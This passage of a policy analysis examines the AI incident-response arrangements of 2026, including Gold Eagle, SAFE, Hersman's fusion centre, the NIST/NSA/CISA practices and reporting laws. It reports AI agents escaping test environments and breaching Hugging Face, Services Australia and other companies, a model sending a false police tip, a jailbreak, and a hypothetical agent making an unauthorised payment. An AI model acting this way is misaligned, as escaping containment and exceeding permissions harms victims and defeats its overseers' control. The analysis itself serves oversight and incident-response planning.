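Waking Shark II also provides evidence for the other side, since Chris Keeling thought the presence of the authorities may have stifled discussion. But the audience was large, and many participants might have kept quiet in front of their competitors anyway. The Swedish study found that cooperation suffers when people do not feel free to admit mistakes, which makes the concern about regulators plausible, but it did not test the effect of having a regulator present.

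The nuclear example may not transfer well to AI, because a developer that regrets being candid in a voluntary exercise can skip the next one. The 2015 law on sharing cyber information is only partly reassuring, because it may not cover an admission that the night shift has no authority to stop a run.

The US Treasury's Hamilton exercises for banks offer a possible compromise. Supervisors hear the results through a committee, yet banks have shared information in the exercises that they would once have guarded. So companies can be fairly open even when they know their supervisors will learn the results, although nobody has compared the same exercise with and without regulators present.

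For AI incidents, the organisers could divide the session in two. Engineers and security staff from the companies and a response agency would first work through the scenario without the regulator. The regulator would then join to hear an agreed list of weaknesses and corrective actions. The regulator would miss some of the detail, and the companies might soften the list before the regulator heard it. The response agency could limit this softening by writing the list itself. Everyone would need to know before the exercise what the regulator would be told.

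## What prompted the AI incident-response bodies of 2026

Between June and November 2026, governments, companies and researchers set up or proposed eight arrangements that could help with AI incidents. Most followed a powerful new model, an executive order or a real break-in. Nobody has publicly named an exercise as the reason for any of them, although exercises may have shaped some details.

The arrangements serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguished three activities in its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice after the event, usually from a company to an authority. Incident response is containing an incident while it is happening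 and then recovering from it. Most of the new arrangements are for sharing information, and none is clearly an emergency service that a victim could call at any hour.

| Date in 2026 | Arrangement | Mandate | Members | Legal force | Status by mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | US coordination group, probably the same as the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Coordinate work on software flaws that AI finds | Federal agencies, AI developers, essential-service providers | Executive order; voluntary for companies | Starting up |
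| 15 July | AI Threat Fusion Center | Exchange classified intelligence on misuse of AI | Agencies and leading developers | None | A researcher's proposal |
| 4 August | Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Study AI incidents and near misses in confidence | An alliance of over 120 organisations is behind it | Voluntary | Draft principles |
| 25 September | US-China AI incident channel | Contact between governments about AI incidents | The two governments | Political agreement | Announced |
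| By early October | White House AI task force | Includes developer standards and reports of AI-powered attacks | CISA apparently absent | Unclear | Active |
| 16 October | Ten practices for control incidents | Guide developers before, during and after an incident | NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them for developers | Voluntary | Published |
| November | NIST community of interest and Task Group 8 | Exchange lessons and inform guidance | Government, industry, academia and others | Voluntary | Planned, with no deadlines |
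| Late 2026 or early 2027 | AI safety standards body | Set standards | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Private, without government oversight | Planned |

Little is public about who will pay for this. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that NIST's AI centre, now CAISSI, had roughly $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for the UK AI Security Institute. CAISSI is one of the two centres to which developers are meant to send details of control incidents.

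### New models and the clearinghouse for software flaws

The July coordination group has the clearest official explanation. President Trump ordered it in June, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Anthropic and OpenAI had released models that could find large numbers of software flaws, and officials feared that attackers would use such models against hospitals, banks and energy networks. In the group, developers and essential-service providers tell each other about flaws they have found to avoid duplicating work.

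Gold Eagle comes from the same June order and does the same job. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Officials check reports of flaws, remove duplicates and pass the confirmed ones to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The institute took on the first computer emergency team after the Morris worm of 1988, so part of the new arrangement relies on an institution founded after an earlier incident.

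The government could start Gold Eagle within weeks partly because its task was narrow and the agencies and the platform already existed. The narrow task also limits its use in a control incident. Gold Eagle can help get a flaw fixed if an agent leaves its test environment through an unknown flaw in a commercial product, but not if the agent leaves because an engineer connected the wrong cable, since there is then no product flaw to report.

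CISA helps run Gold Eagle but has no visible place in the White House's AI task force, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (2026) that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. Any government contacts that survive from the JCDC exercises are probably at CISA, so the task force may have to build its own.

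On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The date comes from EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026), which credits Reuters. Twenty-two months earlier, CISA had used its playbook to invite reports of attacks on AI systems. The two kinds of attack differ somewhat, since an attacker can use AI against a bank that has no AI systems. Still, officials were again discussing how to encourage reporting, which suggests that voluntary reporting had not become routine.

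### Hersman's case for a standing centre

On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that worked only in limited cases. The two sides reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June.

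*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that officials and the company had no standard process and no shared account of the facts, so they improvised. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls this a "pickup game". She expects the next dispute to concern biology, where she says government and industry have no established channel. Much of the relevant intelligence is classified, and a company that sends its findings to the wrong person could break export-control law, so silence is legally safer.

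As a remedy, she proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center with secure rooms, classified computers and staff who hold security clearances. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use and findings about their models, but would not share identifiable user logs. Agencies would share intelligence about who is trying to misuse the models. Legal firewalls would stop officials from using the information companies share to punish those companies.

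Her case is stronger for biology than for the June dispute. Both sides apparently knew about the jailbreak but disagreed about how serious it was. Better information might have shortened the 18 days without settling that disagreement. Her firewalls would also have made the centre awkward to use. If Anthropic had reported the jailbreak there, officials arguably could not have relied on its report when they ordered the withdrawal.

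One objection is that the government should strengthen the bodies it has, such as NIST's centre, instead of adding another. Hersman answers that existing bodies lack the necessary legal powers and classified systems, and have too few cleared staff. That seems right for secret intelligence about weapons, but it is less convincing for control incidents, where the most useful evidence is usually in the developer's own logs.

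Hersman wants officials and developers to hold a series of tabletop exercises, covering both ordinary days and crises, while they design the centre. This is the most direct proposal of 2026 for making exercises part of how a body is founded. But the exercises would refine a centre she already thinks necessary, much as the second JCDC exercise refined a playbook CISA had already promised.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June had given agencies 120 days, until about 3 October, to build partnerships with AI companies. Hersman hoped the agencies would include the centre in that work. The government does not appear to have announced such a partnership.

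### Who learned of the summer's incidents, and when

In July, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not warn the company. According to CNAS, OpenAI apparently did not know that its models were responsible until roughly a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

A better contact list would not have fixed this, because OpenAI could not warn anybody about an escape it had not noticed, and Hugging Face could call OpenAI only if it knew whose agents had got in. Hugging Face had sent Ian Reynolds to a panel on responsibility for AI agents at a workshop two months earlier, according to NIST's agenda. He may have met useful people there, but there is no public record that anyone called them in July.

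Australia waited much longer. OpenAI notified it 84 days after a breach involving Services Australia's Medicare portal, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He does not say which Australian office received the notice or how OpenAI sent it. His company sells security services, which gives him an interest in stressing the danger to customers, so the figure would benefit from a second source.

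He gives two other delays from the same months. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The Philadelphia figure is the time to detection, Google's is the time to confirmation, and Australia's is the time to notification. If OpenAI was unaware of the breach for most of the 84 days, it needed better monitoring, but a joint exercise might have helped if it knew early and spent weeks deciding whom to tell.

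Evidence can be lost during such delays. According to the article, organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. With that limit, Australian investigators would have had six days left to save the oldest records, and the companies in Google's case would already have lost theirs.

OpenAI took part in JCDC's 2024 exercise in Reston, and Australia's cyber agency observed it. The two therefore had a chance to meet two years before OpenAI needed to tell the Australian government about a breach. Services Australia is a different agency, and the people involved may have changed jobs, but the case does not support the idea that a shared exercise leads to quick notification.

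### SAFE and the developers' own standards body

Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance announced SAFE on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports the Linux Foundation's explanation that companies usually investigate AI incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. The article also links the proposal to tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real targets, so real incidents most likely prompted SAFE.

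Under the draft principles, members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations promptly and review the whole system around a model, including its human operators. No single company could control the findings. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects the near-miss reports to be the most valuable part, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. He also notes that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no software patch to issue, so ordinary channels for reporting flaws are poorly suited to such cases.

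SAFE had draft principles and an open request for proposals 14 days after the disclosure. By comparison, the computer emergency team formed in 1988 had a sponsor and a host within 12 days of the Morris worm.

Nvidia also attended the Reston exercise, where companies and agencies discussed what they could share. Its staff might have remembered the difficulty of sharing, but the public account of SAFE does not mention JCDC.

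Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate body to set AI safety standards without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources. The three companies could agree on a common way to grade incidents or a deadline for warning victims, and they control the staff who would have to comply. But victims would have no obvious say, and nobody outside the industry could force a member to follow the rules.

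### What the October practices ask of developers

The ten practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October 2026) are the most detailed American guidance on control incidents. In practice 2.2, the agencies ask developers to run drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill that ends when engineers have shut down the agent would therefore be incomplete, because someone must also practise telling the victim and the government. However, the agencies do not ask for an agency or a possible victim to take part, so a developer could satisfy the practice by rehearsing notification among its own employees.

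Two neighbouring practices would make drills more useful. Under practice 2.3, the agencies ask for a channel through which outsiders can report a control incident to the developer. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July if it had suspected OpenAI. Under practice 2.1, they ask each developer to set criteria for grading severity, but they also list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until the agencies settle on a scale, one company may treat an incident as minor when another would call it an emergency. The European officials who played ministers in RAND's exercises faced the same lack of agreed thresholds.

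After an incident, a developer following the practices would first notify everyone whose systems its agent had compromised, including systems used only to reach the final target. According to the National Law Review, it would also give their security staff a timeline and transcripts. Its reports to CAISSI and the NSA would concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it broke into. It would also write an after-action report and, before restarting, check that its stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. This check resembles a retest, which many exercise findings never receive.

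According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the developer should then tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. This wording gives companies a good deal of discretion. OpenAI, for example, could argue that it notified Australia as early as was feasible.

The boldest part of the guidance is its inclusion of near misses. The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to send a payment it was not told to make, and the bank's fraud filter might happen to stop it. No money has moved and there is no victim to complain, so only the developer can report it.

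Developers have reasons to keep quiet about such events. The agencies do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications between a lawyer and a client out of court. The National Law Review's contributors suggest planning investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, and a company that follows this advice may share less. The protections in the 2015 cyber information-sharing law may not cover the developer's own records of how the agent reasoned. CNAS proposes extending the law to cover misalignment, its term for systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend.

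The number of reports could also become a problem. Some of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred over the summer (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). If CAISSI received 1,000 reports a year and spent two working days on each, it would need about nine full-time analysts, which is a manageable but substantial commitment for a centre with about $10 million.

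The practices may gain force without becoming law. The National Law Review's contributors expect courts to use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the definitions to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. If they are right, a developer that skipped its drills might have to justify that in court. The contributors are lawyers who advise companies on such risks, so they know the subject but also have an interest in the forecast.

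### How NIST arrived at the practices

NIST describes the practices as progress on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. In that plan, the administration told NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of incident-response teams. Raunak and Cihon quote the plan's example of "fly-away kits", portable equipment that a team can take to an incident.

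NIST had announced its workshop on the subject by 31 March 2026 and held it on 14 May. More than 400 people took part, and the speakers included incident responders from Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Google. The work began before the June dispute and the July breach, so neither can have prompted it.

But the incidents probably changed the direction of the work. In May, Raunak and Cihon proposed two streams of work, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on harm from misuse and malfunction. They did not propose separate guidance for agents that escape their limits during training, which the agencies published five months later. Johnson connects the guidance to a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

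The history of Task Group 8 supports this reading. In June, NIST's consortium of outside organisations had six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation and biological security, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. None was devoted to containing agents. By October, members of Task Group 8, which covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, had commented on the draft practices. In November, NIST still listed convening the group among its plans, so it may have consulted the members before their regular meetings began.

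NIST published its report on the May workshop in November. Participants had warned that agents could fail faster than people could react, and that isolating one computer might not stop an agent with access to several services. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to computer incidents, possibly with one part on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction. Raunak and Cihon had brought these same two streams to the workshop, so the 400 participants seem to have added detail to the plan more than they changed it.

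### What became of the AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan also called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI threats. The centre does not seem to have opened in the 16 months since. In August the Linux Foundation complained that the industry had no widely adopted framework for sharing AI failures in confidence, which also suggests that no such centre was providing one, although an AI-ISAC might have dealt mainly with attacks.

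NIST's assignment from the same plan was easier than founding an AI-ISAC, which needs members, a host and money every year. NIST already had staff and could show progress with a workshop and a document. JCDC's AI group might have been a natural starting point for an AI-ISAC, but JCDC lost most of its contractors in the month the White House published the plan. Gold Eagle has since taken over part of the job, sharing information about software flaws, and SAFE would cover another part if it opens. That leaves less reason to found an AI-ISAC, although none of the other bodies yet offers a single place to report every kind of AI threat.

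### Legal duties to report and to exercise

Under the October practices, developers should meet their legal duties to report cyber incidents to CISA, but most private companies do not yet have a general duty to report. Only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA for now, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Congress passed a broader requirement in 2022 that would give critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

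CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final CIRCIA rule on cyber incident reporting, and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). Whether AI developers will have to comply depends on the final text. A report in August urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge, according to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). Such a designation could strengthen the case for applying the rule to AI developers.

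Some laws require AI developers themselves to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. These duties mostly concern severe harm, so a near miss or a break-in that hurts nobody may not have to be reported. These laws also do not require developers to rehearse with agencies, as American nuclear operators must.

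Members of Congress have proposed more. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, nearly four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the July breach did not prompt the bill, though it may help it. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks, according to ExecutiveGov. The board would have no regulatory powers. It would address a concern critics raised with CyberScoop, that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to examine incidents like the Hugging Face breach. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

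The Frontier Model Forum warned at the May workshop against assuming that a duty to report incidents can replace the ability to respond to them. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, and it also argued against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, but its warning is sound. If OpenAI already knew of the breach, a 72-hour rule might have given Australia notice weeks earlier, though it still would not have given anyone in Canberra the means to stop the agent.

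### Whether exercises played any part

The clearest sign of an exercise's influence on the new work is JCDC's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, which Raunak and Cihon took from the playbook and used for the 2026 workshop. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), by another NIST scientist, also refers to a definition shared with the playbook.

JCDC already had most of the wording of its incident definition at the first exercise, so participants can only have refined it. SecurityWeek reported that, at that stage, an incident also had to be serious enough to disrupt the system and require intervention. The version that NIST quotes omits this condition and adds the words "without lawful authority". Participants may have asked for those changes. That would be a real contribution, because without the condition the definition also covers attacks that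 staff catch early.

The agencies do not use JCDC's definition for control incidents in the October practices. Instead, they compare their new term with NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident and with federal law. The playbook's influence is more likely to appear in the part of SP 800-61 on attacks against AI.

The US-China channel matches an exercise's recommendation more closely. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games had wanted a back channel to China, and in September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported. An official who played could have taken the idea back to work. But the summer's incidents and the summit itself are more obvious explanations, and governments have known the value of crisis hotlines since the Cold War.

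Exercises may have had more influence than the public record shows, since confidentiality could be obscuring it and officials rarely say where they first heard an idea. Still, agencies don't usually hide the contribution of a successful exercise, and CISA gave the JCDC exercises more credit for its playbook than they deserved. In its published accounts, NIST attributed the October practices to the Action Plan, existing cybersecurity guidance and its own experience testing models. It also mentioned the comments from Task Group 8, but it did not credit an exercise. On this evidence, exercises probably supplied some vocabulary and perhaps a few ideas, but the new arrangements would have appeared without them.

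Exercises may have more influence on what NIST does next. Participants in the May workshop discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute exercise about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. NIST says its planned community of interest could use exercises to find gaps in its guidance. If NIST published the findings of each exercise and cited them when it revised SP 800-61, outsiders could see for the first time which sentences in a federal AI guide came from an exercise.
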